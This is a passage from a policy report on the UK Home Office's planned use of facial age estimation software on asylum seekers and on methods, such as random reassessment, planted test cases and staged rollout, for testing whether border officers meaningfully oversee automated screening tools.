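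Cognitec replied that demographic bias affects every algorithm NIST has tested, that the causes are complex and often involve image quality, and that its own algorithm has low bias compared with others of similar accuracy. The company says it is working to reduce the bias. All of this may be true and useful to a buyer choosing between algorithms, but it doesn't help a 16-year-old from Guinea whose age is estimated at 20.

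### Raising the challenge age

An immigration authority could set a margin above 18, so that an estimate counted towards adulthood only if it reached, say, 21 or 24. Shops that sell alcohol commonly use a similar margin, setting a "challenge age" of 25 and asking for proof of age from any customer whom the software estimates to be younger. The Home Office suggests that such a margin could reflect its existing rule that a person must look "significantly over 18".

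Suppose there are three groups of 1,000 people, and the age estimates for each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. The estimates centre on 16 for 16-year-olds in group A, on 18 for 16-year-olds in group B, and on 21 for 20-year-olds who claim to be children.

| Challenge age | 16-year-olds in group A classed as adults | 16-year-olds in group B classed as adults | Group B rate compared with group A | 20-year-olds classed as children |
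|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 252 | 500 | 2 times | 159 |
| 21 | 48 | 159 | 3 times | 500 |
| 24 | 4 | 23 | 6 times | 841 |

Raising the challenge age from 18 to 24 prevents nearly all children from being wrongly classified as adults, but it also means that most 20-year-olds are not identified as adults. The leaked report acknowledged this trade-off and said it was important to consider where to set the threshold.

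In the example, raising the challenge age shrinks the gap between A and B from 248 children to 19, but B's error rate rises from twice A's to six times A's. A high threshold leaves only extreme overestimates, and a group whose estimates already run high has more of them. Lighthouse Reports found the same pattern in Cognitec's real results. A West African 16-year-old was more than twice as likely as an Eastern European one to be classified as an adult with a challenge age of 18, and more than ten times as likely with a challenge age of 24.

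That finding could mislead if it were used to argue for a low threshold. Group B gains most from a higher threshold, which spares 477 of its children from the error, compared with 248 in group A. A court might conclude from the ratio alone that the department had made discrimination worse, but it would conclude the opposite from the number of children in adult hotels. The sensible reading is that a high challenge age reduces the harm but does not remove the bias.

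An adult mistaken for a child is also more likely to be reassessed than a child mistaken for an adult. Councils receive the 20-year-olds whom officers give the benefit of the doubt, so social workers would assess most of them, although an adult might live or study alongside children until then. Nobody automatically reassesses a 16-year-old placed in an adult hotel. This difference favours a high challenge age, but raising it makes the software less useful for identifying adults who pose as children, which is the purpose ministers have stressed.

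### What officers would do with the estimate

The Home Office's main assurance is that the tool "does not replace or overrule human judgement". Officers would not use it when they are satisfied that someone is a child. When they have doubts, they would use the estimate as one more piece of information to "test their judgement". The department says that in cases of uncertainty it will always treat the person as a child until further assessment. On paper, officers who have met the person review every estimate individually and have full power to disagree with it.

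Whether that protects children depends on how officers combine the estimate with their own impression, which tests of the software alone cannot show. Suppose officers doubt the ages of 1,000 people who are in fact children. Without the software, they would wrongly class 200 as adults. The software estimates that 450 of the children are adults, including 150 of those 200.

| How officers use the estimate | Children classed as adults |
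|---|---|
| They class someone as an adult only if they and the software agree | 150 |
| They ignore it | 200 |
| They always follow it | 450 |
| They class someone as an adult if either they or the software says so | 500 |

The software and its test results are the same in every row. In the first row, 50 children who would otherwise have been missed are identified, but more adults are also accepted as children. In the last row, the number of missed cases more than doubles. Nobody would write that last rule into guidance, but officers could gradually start following it if they let a high age estimate settle their doubts but not a low one.

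Research on automation bias does not predict which row would apply, since the Dutch civil servants in one experiment deferred no more to an algorithm than to a human expert. The American detention tool is a more worrying precedent, although it mainly assessed risk. ICE officers rejected most of its recommendations to release people but hardly any of its recommendations to detain them. British officers who hear ministers talk about adults claiming to be children might well give more weight to an estimate of 22 than to one of 17.

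The software's errors are also likely to overlap with the officers' own. Officers would use it only on people who look older than they say they are, and it relies on much the same signs of age that made the officers doubtful. If a boy's skin has weathered on the journey, an officer may think he is 20 and the software may estimate the same age. The officer would then take the estimate as confirmation, even though it is based largely on the same evidence.

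Facial age estimation could weaken the rule that two officers must decide independently. If each officer wrongly took a given child for an adult one time in five, and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong only one time in 25. Their errors are already related because they look at the same face, and if they also see the same age estimate, the second opinion may add very little. The Home Office could reduce this problem by having each officer record a view before seeing the estimate, but it has not announced how the procedure will work.

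How the screen presents the result could matter as much as the algorithm. An officer who sees "Estimated age: 19" may conclude that the person is an adult, whereas "between 16 and 22" would make clear that the person could still be a child. According to the guide, decisions will be "made with greater confidence", but an officer can become more confident without becoming more accurate, and would then have less reason to give the person the benefit of the doubt.

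### Objections from outside, and the department's replies

In June 2026, Human Rights Watch, Foxglove and 61 other organisations asked the Home Office in an open letter to halt the plan. They raised concerns about accuracy, discrimination, the plan's legal basis, its safeguards and who would be accountable for mistakes. Human Rights Watch also objected to the department presenting the tool as a means of increasing deportations, which in its view casts asylum seekers as frauds before anyone has assessed them. It believes no other government uses the technology like this and worries that others would copy Britain.

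EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation* summarises the demands of the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium. The consortium accepts that the software might help with initial decisions, but wants it to remain advisory and never be the sole or deciding reason for treating someone as an adult. It also wants independent validation and an assessment of the software's effect on children's rights before anyone uses it. It doubts that developers have tested such systems on young people like those seeking asylum, many of whom have gone through hunger, illness and trauma that change how old they look.

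Social workers object to judging age from the face. Sam Baron, who heads the British Association of Social Workers, told LBC that a 16-year-old and an 18-year-old from Syria can look the same to AI, while a social worker can ask about their lives. The Home Office largely agrees that this fuller assessment is valuable and says the software will not replace it. Jha responds that the harm would happen earlier, because the software would be used at the border, before a social worker and usually before a lawyer is involved, and a child whom officers class as an adult there may never reach the fuller assessment.

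The department attributes many of the concerns to misunderstanding. It stresses that the software does not identify anyone or make the decision, and that it spares children the intrusive scans ministers once considered. It acknowledges in its guide that performance can vary with ethnicity, skin tone, gender, place of birth and image quality. The minister said that demographic differences and the department's legal duty to consider equality had been "a crucial part" of testing, and that Cognitec had trained the algorithm on millions of faces of many ages and ethnicities. These replies deal well with the claim that a machine will decide who is a child, but they do not establish how many more or fewer children officers will misjudge once they have the tool.

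The Home Office closed its scientific committee on age estimation days before announcing the AI plan. In Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*, two former members said the department had not consulted them. One of them, the medical statistician Tim Cole, suspects that it closed the committee because its members would have been "quite damning", though the timing alone does not prove this. He said officials considered the committee's expertise too specialised to be relevant to facial age estimation, although its members studied how bodies grow and age. The ministerial statement of July 2025 thanked the committee for its work and promised to go on consulting experts.

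### The National Physical Laboratory's review

In response to the demand for independent scrutiny, the Home Office told Lighthouse Reports that it had commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to independently review "testing and trial reports". The department does not appear to have published terms of reference for the review, and no findings seemed to be public by December 2026.

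The laboratory is a credible choice for judging whether a test measured an algorithm's errors properly. It has examined a Home Office system before, and criticism followed. In response to its December 2025 report on the facial recognition algorithm in the Police National Database, the government said it had already acted on the findings (Home Office, *Police*, 2025). That report covered a different technology and, like the leaked evaluation, focused more on an algorithm than on the people who use it.

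As the department describes it, the laboratory will review reports of tests that others have carried out, but that description does not commit it to testing officers as they use the tool. The laboratory could still assess officers' decisions if the trials include them, for example by recording what officers concluded before and after they saw an estimate and what social workers later found. If the trials record only the software's estimates, the laboratory could not judge from the reports whether officers correct the software's mistakes.

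## Who can test human oversight, and by what methods

The National Physical Laboratory can examine the Home Office's trial reports because the Home Office asked it to. Other outsiders would first have to find out that a tool exists, then obtain records showing how officers use it. This access affects what anyone can learn about human oversight at least as much as the choice of test does.

### A register closed to the public

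Under the EU's AI Act, suppliers and public authorities must register high-risk systems in an EU database. The public can read most of it, but entries for police, migration, asylum and border systems go into a secure section. According to the European Commission's *Article 49* page, only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise these systems may read that section.

The secure entries also contain less. Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces the registration forms and marks the parts omitted for border systems. A supplier must give the system's name, its purpose and the countries where it is available, but not the data it relies on or how it works. The authority using the system omits the summaries of its impact assessments. A supplier that considers its system exempt from the high-risk class need not explain why. An official with permission to read the register might therefore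 learn that a country scores arrivals for trafficking, but not which answers raise the score.

Some vulnerability tools may end up in the public part by accident, because the secure part covers only systems from points 1, 6 and 7 of the Act's high-risk list, and a program that ranks asylum seekers for housing probably belongs under point 5. A points score with fixed rules would appear in neither part, because it is not an AI system.

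Statewatch's *EU's secretive security AI plans need critical democratic scrutiny, says new report* argues that the Act will make "meaningful supervision" of police and migration AI "extremely difficult". It also says that the European Clearing Board, a group of police officials, worked to weaken the safeguards. The prediction seems fair for journalists, lawyers and researchers, but official supervisors are better placed because the Act gives them access to much more than the register.

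### Refusals and partial answers

In Britain, outsiders have mostly relied on freedom of information requests. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes a year of requests before the Home Office released some information on IPIC, the program that recommends cases for immigration enforcement. In July 2017, the border inspectorate disclosed the department's visa-sorting tool, which had been in development and use since 2015. The Home Office still refused to give full details of how the tool worked, according to openDemocracy's *Price and prejudice*.

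A public body can sometimes refuse even to say whether it holds information. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the ICO, Britain's information regulator, let the department decline to confirm or deny that it held information about working with Turkey on irregular migration. The request did not concern software, but the exemption, which protects international relations, could also cover a tool that Britain shared with another government.

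In October 2026 the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, published *Automated Discrimination*, a report on the Home Office's use of AI. According to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which relays the Guardian's account, the uses described in the report include spotting sham marriages, checking new arrivals' phones and summarising asylum interviews, with age determination also planned. The group complained that the department tests AI with almost no public disclosure, and that officials cite national security when they refuse information requests or redact what they release. It wants an open register of government AI tools and a narrower definition of national security. The Home Office replied that trained specialists make asylum decisions, and that it regularly evaluates its tools and plans to publish updated results.

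Some government test results are public. Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* reports the results of a government pilot of the program that summarises asylum interviews. About 9% of the summaries were inaccurate, and fewer than half of the caseworkers who tried the program said it gave them the correct information. Open Rights Group's *Digital Privacy*, a briefing from June 2026, says the program was fully introduced in April that year and that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the government's own AI guidance. The program does not assess vulnerability, but a summary that leaves out a remark about threats could keep a caseworker from noticing that an applicant is vulnerable. The pilot's figures do not show how many of the inaccurate summaries caseworkers noticed before deciding the claims.

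### What secrecy protects

Border authorities worry that people who know how a tool works will prepare the right answers. This is a good reason to keep the details of a security check secret. It is also some reason to keep the details of a vulnerability assessment secret, since a smuggler could tell every passenger to report threats. But CBP published its seven vulnerability criteria and relied on officers to check claims at the port, and a nurse can confirm a pregnancy. Publishing the number of vulnerable people a tool misses would not help anyone cheat.

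Secrecy can also protect commercial interests. In an EU-funded trial called iBorderCtrl, an animated border guard interviewed travellers while software looked for signs that they were lying. Verfassungsblog's *EU's AI Act and Migration Control. Shortcomings in Safeguarding Fundamental Rights* (2024) reports that the Court of Justice accepted limited disclosure of the results to protect the businesses involved. The Home Office said it withheld its evaluation of age estimation, which later leaked, because officials needed a private space for debate.

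Confidential access would meet the first two concerns. An auditor with security clearance could inspect the weights, the data and the officers' decisions, and publish only the test's design, sample size and error rates. The third concern would remain, because officials who want a private debate may not want the error rates published either. Confidential access also does little for the nineteen-year-old woman, who needs her own score to contest it.

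A confidential audit would not be independent if the authority chose the auditor, picked the files and could veto publication. At a minimum, the auditor would have to choose the sample of files and decide when to publish.

### Who has a right to look

EU countries must put border AI under the supervision of their data protection authority or a body set up under the same conditions. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, suppliers must give these supervisors full access to the system's documentation and the data used to develop and test it. Supervisors can see the source code only if they need it and other checks have proved insufficient. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can also investigate a simple points score and order an authority to stop using personal data in it.

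These powers are considerable, and the last, the power to stop a tool, is one that institutional oversight requires. A supplier's data sets show how developers built the software, but to judge human oversight, a supervisor would also need the border authority's records of what officers did with the results.

Equality bodies and ombudsmen could originally demand documents directly, but under the amended Act they must go through the supervising authority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated *Article 77*. If the documents do not settle whether someone's rights were breached, the bodies can ask that authority to organise a technical test, though they may struggle to specify one. The Brussels Times' *Fundamental rights bodies face rising threats as EU calls for urgent reforms* summarises a December 2026 European Commission report, which found that such bodies need reliable funding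 and technical expertise. About a fifth reported problems such as intimidation, online attacks or laws that affect their independence.

The Screening Regulation may offer a better way to test oversight. Whether or not the software counts as AI, every member state must have an independent body that monitors fundamental rights during screening, including the vulnerability check. The body must make random and unannounced checks, and the state must give it access to the places, people and documents it needs. FRA's *Monitoring fundamental rights during screening and the asylum border procedure* (2024), the official guide to setting up these bodies, recommends that monitors also sit in on screenings, read electronic records, interview people in private and bring in technical experts. With that access, a monitor could carry out or commission most of the tests described below.

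A monitor can trigger investigations and issue annual recommendations, but the regulation does not give it the power to switch off a program. Its staff need clearance from a national authority before they can see classified information. Goldner Lang (2024) objects that the monitors' remit excludes border surveillance, where she expects most violations. This gap affects vulnerability assessment indirectly, because people whom guards turn back before screening are never assessed.

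Monitors were due to start by mid-June 2026, but FRA's *Gaps persist in fundamental rights monitoring and investigations of rights violations* (2026) found in October that several countries had not fully set them up and only a few had begun monitoring. ECRE's *The EU Pact on Asylum and Migration* reports the same problem, along with concerns about how countries identify vulnerable people. FRA has begun its own study of the new checks, and its *Preliminary medical and vulnerability checks during screening of third-country nationals* (2026) reports limited information on how they work or whether they protect people. Criminal law has done little to make up for weak monitoring. WAM's *EU agency urges protection of migrants' rights at bloc's borders* (2026) cites FRA figures showing that 12 countries opened 322 preliminary investigations into rights violations at borders between 2020 and 2025,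 nine of which led to a conviction.

Britain is outside this system. Its border inspectorate can examine files and publish its findings, as it did with age decisions. The biometrics commissioner has less scope. UA.News' *Wielka Brytania przygotowuje się do wykorzystania rozpoznawania twarzy w kontroli imigracyjnej* reports that in November 2026 he said nobody had consulted him about the use of facial recognition for immigration control, which he said was outside his remit. Campaigners can complain to the data protection regulator, as Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* describes.

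Courts can force an authority to disclose records, and the best evidence on how officers respond to a tool's recommendations came partly from a lawsuit against ICE. But a court can act only if someone brings a claim, and people whose vulnerability a tool fails to detect seldom know that it scored them.

### Reassessing a random sample

The most direct way to estimate how many cases were missed is to take a random sample of the people who were not flagged and have specialists fully assess each one, without knowing what the tool or the officer concluded. In the example of 10,000 arrivals, 7,800 people were not flagged, and the records could not show whether 600 or 2,000 of them were vulnerable. Assessing a random sample of 200 of them would be enough to tell which figure is closer.

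| | If 600 were missed | If 2,000 were missed |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable share of unflagged people | About 8% | About 26% |
| Expected number in a sample of 200 | 15 | 51 |
| Range in 95 samples out of 100 | 8 to 23 | 39 to 63 |

The two ranges do not overlap, so the auditor could tell the situations apart. For a share p and a sample of n people, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If specialists found 15 vulnerable people among the 200, the total number missed would probably lie between about 360 and 940. The tool would then be finding between 60% and 80% of vulnerable people, whereas the records alone were consistent with anything from 15% to 100%. Halving the margin of error would take about 800 assessments.

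Refusals could easily make this test inconclusive. Suppose 40 of the 200 decline the interview and specialists find 15 vulnerable people among the other 160. The sample could then contain anywhere from 15 vulnerable people, if none of the 40 is vulnerable, to 55, if all of them are. That range covers both situations in the table. People who have suffered the most may well be the most likely to decline.

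At three hours per assessment, the sample would take 600 hours, compared with 23,400 for everyone who was not flagged. A ministry could object that those hours should go to the people the tool did flag, since specialists confirm 64% of the flags. Sampling would take time away from them, but until the authority has done it at least once, it cannot know whether it is neglecting 8% or 26% of the people the tool did not flag.

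People can also draw too much from a small sample. *Großbritannien*, an article in the right-wing Austrian paper ZurZeit, claimed that 80% of about 34,500 British grants of asylum were probably wrong. The figure came from an internal check in which the checkers doubted 37 of 47 decisions. John Tuckett, the chief inspector of borders, had called the check a limited exercise. The true share could be anywhere from 65% to 88% if staff picked the 47 at random, and if they picked files that already looked doubtful, the result is weak evidence about the rest.

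### When the specialists are wrong

Specialists make mistakes too. Suppose they recognise 90% of vulnerable people and wrongly count 5% of everyone else as vulnerable. If the true share of vulnerable people is p, they would report a share of 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p). They would report nearly 12% when the true share is 8%, and 27% when it is 26%. When few people are vulnerable, even a small rate of false findings inflates the result, because that rate applies to the many people who are not vulnerable. In the first case the specialists would report 23 vulnerable people in the sample, of whom about nine were not.

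Silence has the opposite effect. If specialists make no false findings but recognise only 60% of vulnerable people, because the others will not talk to them either, a true share of 26% appears as 15%.

An auditor who knew both of the specialists' error rates could calculate the true share of vulnerable people as (r − f)/(s − f), where r is the share the specialists report, s is the proportion of vulnerable people they recognise, and f is the proportion of others they wrongly count. Having a second specialist independently assess some of the same people would show how often the two disagree, but not what someone hides from both out of fear. The auditor could at least write down the criteria in advance and report pregnancies separately from judgements about trafficking.

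### Comparing two groups

A sample of 200 is much too small to test for most kinds of discrimination. Suppose 5% of unflagged people in one group are vulnerable and 10% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² = 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025 ≈ 430

people in each group. Detecting 5% against 6% would take about 8,200 in each. A nationality with 300 arrivals a year cannot supply even the smaller number, so the auditor would have to combine several years or several countries.

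Mistakes by specialists make this harder. With the error rates above, true rates of 5% and 10% would appear as about 9% and 13.5%, and the auditor would need about 870 people in each group. The difference can disappear if specialists make more mistakes in one group than in the other. If they recognise 90% of the vulnerable people in the first group but only 45% in the second, because they are working through a poor interpreter, the measured rate will be 4.5% in both groups.

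An auditor checking for bias must also compare the share of vulnerable people the tool missed in each group, which is the number of missed cases divided by the total of missed and confirmed cases. In the earlier example of two tools, tool Y missed 25% of vulnerable people in both groups. But among the people it did not flag, 6% of group A and 17% of group B were vulnerable, because group B contained more vulnerable people to begin with. An auditor who compared only the samples of unflagged people would wrongly conclude that the tool was biased.

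### Recording the officer's view first

An authority can find out what the software adds to an officer's judgement by having the officer record one conclusion before seeing the software's result and another afterwards. Specialists then need to examine only the cases in which the two conclusions differ.

Suppose officers change their minds in 60 of 1,000 cases after seeing the tool's advice, and specialists agree with the change in 35 and disagree in 25. That is a net improvement of ten decisions. Even if the advice were worthless, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four, so the authority would need more cases before claiming success. The method also cannot detect vulnerable people whom both the officer and the tool missed, because the officer's answer did not change in those cases.

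Having officers record their own answer before they see the software's takes a few minutes a case. The main objection is that it alters the behaviour it measures. Some officers will defend their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent, while others will fill it in carelessly because they can revise it later. If the software uses a simple points score, officers will soon learn to work out the total in their heads. The method suits age estimation better, since officers cannot guess the software's estimate.

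### Test cases with known answers

Airports regularly test X-ray screeners with software that inserts images of weapons into scans of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. A border authority could similarly add invented files to the queue, some with deliberately wrong scores, and record whether officers correct them. The other invented files would need correct scores, or an officer who rejected every score would appear to perform well. If officers corrected 30 of 50 planted errors, their true correction rate would probably be between 46% and 72%.

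This method is cheap enough to repeat every month, and unlike most methods it provides undisputed answers. However, it only tests whether officers notice clues that somebody has written into the file. An officer might spot a nurse's note about a pregnancy in every test and still miss the nineteen-year-old woman, whose file contained no note. Actors playing applicants could test the interview as well, at much greater expense. Officers may resent the deception, though it helps to tell them that tests take place without saying when.

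### Introducing a tool in stages

None of these tests directly compares officers who have the tool with officers who do not. An authority could make that comparison by introducing the tool gradually. Suppose the authority has eight reception centres, and two start using the software each quarter, in an order drawn by lot. At any time in the first nine months, the auditor can compare centres with and without the software by reassessing random samples of people at both.

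In June 2017, ICE made two changes everywhere on the same day, so Hausman could not separate their effects. He probably could have if ICE had made one change at a time in a few offices.

Comparing whole centres requires a larger sample because people at the same centre resemble one another. They meet the same officers and often came on the same boats. If each centre contributes 100 people and the correlation between them is 0.02, the auditor needs about three times as many people as in a simple comparison of individuals (1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98). With only eight centres, a new smuggling route or one bad manager can still distort the result. Ministries also dislike waiting a year to install a system they have already bought.

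### Logs, follow-up and delayed removal

Logs are the easiest evidence to collect because the software can record every case. Auditors can use time records to identify nominal review, since an officer who opens a twelve-page file for 15 seconds has not reviewed it. But a longer time does not prove that a review was genuine, because an officer who leaves the file open for ten minutes may be doing something else. Officers' recorded reasons for both accepting and rejecting advice show what they say they considered, but these reasons tend to turn into stock phrases, which an auditor can detect by counting identical entries. Staff unions may object to the surveillance.

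The AI Act requires authorities to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but it does not generally require those logs to record how long an official spent on a case. Six months is also short, since some people take that long to talk about what happened to them.

Following people for longer could pick up these late disclosures. An authority might choose 500 arrivals at random and, with their agreement, check after six months and two years whether a doctor, a social worker or a court has reached a different conclusion. The cost is moderate, but results come late, perhaps after the authority has replaced the tool. Many people will move or lose touch, and keeping a long-term file on an asylum seeker is itself a privacy risk.

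Removal ends most follow-up, so the authority would have to suspend it for anyone in a sample until the reassessment is complete. If the sample is random, nobody can get into it by asking. This removes most of the incentive to invent problems in order to stay, which a ministry might fear the suspension would create. Suspending the removal of 200 people for two weeks would add at most 2,800 days of accommodation. The delay should not extend anyone's detention, because the audit would then harm the people it is supposed to protect.

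### A failure rate that ends use

An audit may change nothing if the authority decides what counts as failure after seeing the results. The authority could instead commit in advance to stop using the tool if, say, specialists find 30 or more vulnerable people in a sample of 200 unflagged arrivals. In the 10,000-arrival example, this rule would almost never stop the tool if 8% of unflagged arrivals were vulnerable, and would almost always stop it if 26% were. If the true share were 15%, the rule would stop the tool about half the time.

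Frequent testing needs a stricter rule for deciding that a tool has failed. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of failing an adequate tool, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%.

If officers working alone miss more people than they do with the tool, stopping its use makes things worse. The limit should therefore depend on how officers performed before they had the tool, which means measuring their performance before introducing it. Somebody outside the authority also needs the power to enforce the limit, since a ministry under pressure to clear a backlog has a strong incentive to grant itself an extension.

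### What authorities do already

Border authorities already use parts of several methods, but mostly not the parts that test human oversight.

| Method | Closest known practice | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Random reassessment | British inspectors sampled 100 age decisions | A second assessment for everyone in the sample |
| Officer's view first | ICE officers recorded agreement or disagreement | A view from before they saw the advice |
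| Known answers | The Home Office tested age software on 2.5 million images | The officers |
| Staged introduction | ICE revised its tool repeatedly | Offices still using the old version for comparison |
| Logs | ICE and IPIC required reasons for rejecting advice | Reasons for accepting it |
| Follow-up | British auditors traced 5,000 asylum claimants | A known outcome for more than half of them |
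| Suspended removal | Some asylum appeals suspend removal | Cover for people who do not appeal |
| Failure rate fixed in advance | No published example found | Everything |

Impact assessments do not fill these gaps. The AI Act requires a public authority to describe, before it first uses a high-risk system, who will be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee the system and what the authority will do if harm occurs. The GDPR's data protection assessment covers necessity, risks and safeguards. Neither requires an experiment or a random sample, so an authority could complete the section on oversight by writing that a trained officer reviews each case, without evidence that such officers catch mistakes.

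Canada's directive on automated decisions goes somewhat further. Before using a system above the lowest impact level, a department must have qualified experts review it and must publish at least a summary of their findings. The department must also test for unintended bias and monitor results. A good reviewer might recommend reassessing unflagged people or planting test cases, but the department can satisfy the directive without doing either. Green's proposal is much stricter because it would require proof that oversight works before an agency adopts a tool.

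### The ethics of randomising protection

None of these methods requires anyone to withhold protection from trafficking victims. The law entitles victims to protection, so allocating it by lottery would be indefensible. In a random reassessment, the people selected get an extra chance of help, and everyone else is treated as they would have been without it.

An extra interview can still do harm. Someone held in a screening centre may think refusing will count against her, and describing a rape to a second stranger may add to her distress. The specialists would need to be independent of the border authority and free not to question her. She would also need a binding promise that nothing she tells them will be used against her asylum claim. If they find she is vulnerable, they must get her help, even though they then cannot learn what would have happened to her without it.

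Staged introduction is more troubling, because for some months people at one centre will have a worse procedure than people at another. Arrivals cannot choose their centre, and most of the benefit goes to people who come later. Defenders can reply that nobody knows in advance which procedure is worse, and that chance already determines which officer someone meets. This defence fails once there is good evidence against using a tool on a particular group. After the leaked British evaluation, for example, nobody could claim that age estimation was as likely as not to be safe for girls from Sub-Saharan Africa.

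A trial could limit the danger by letting officers change a decision from adult to child because of a low age estimate, but not from child to adult because of a high one. The Home Office could then learn how many wrong decisions about children the software helps correct, without causing new ones. It would not learn how well officers use the software to identify adults.
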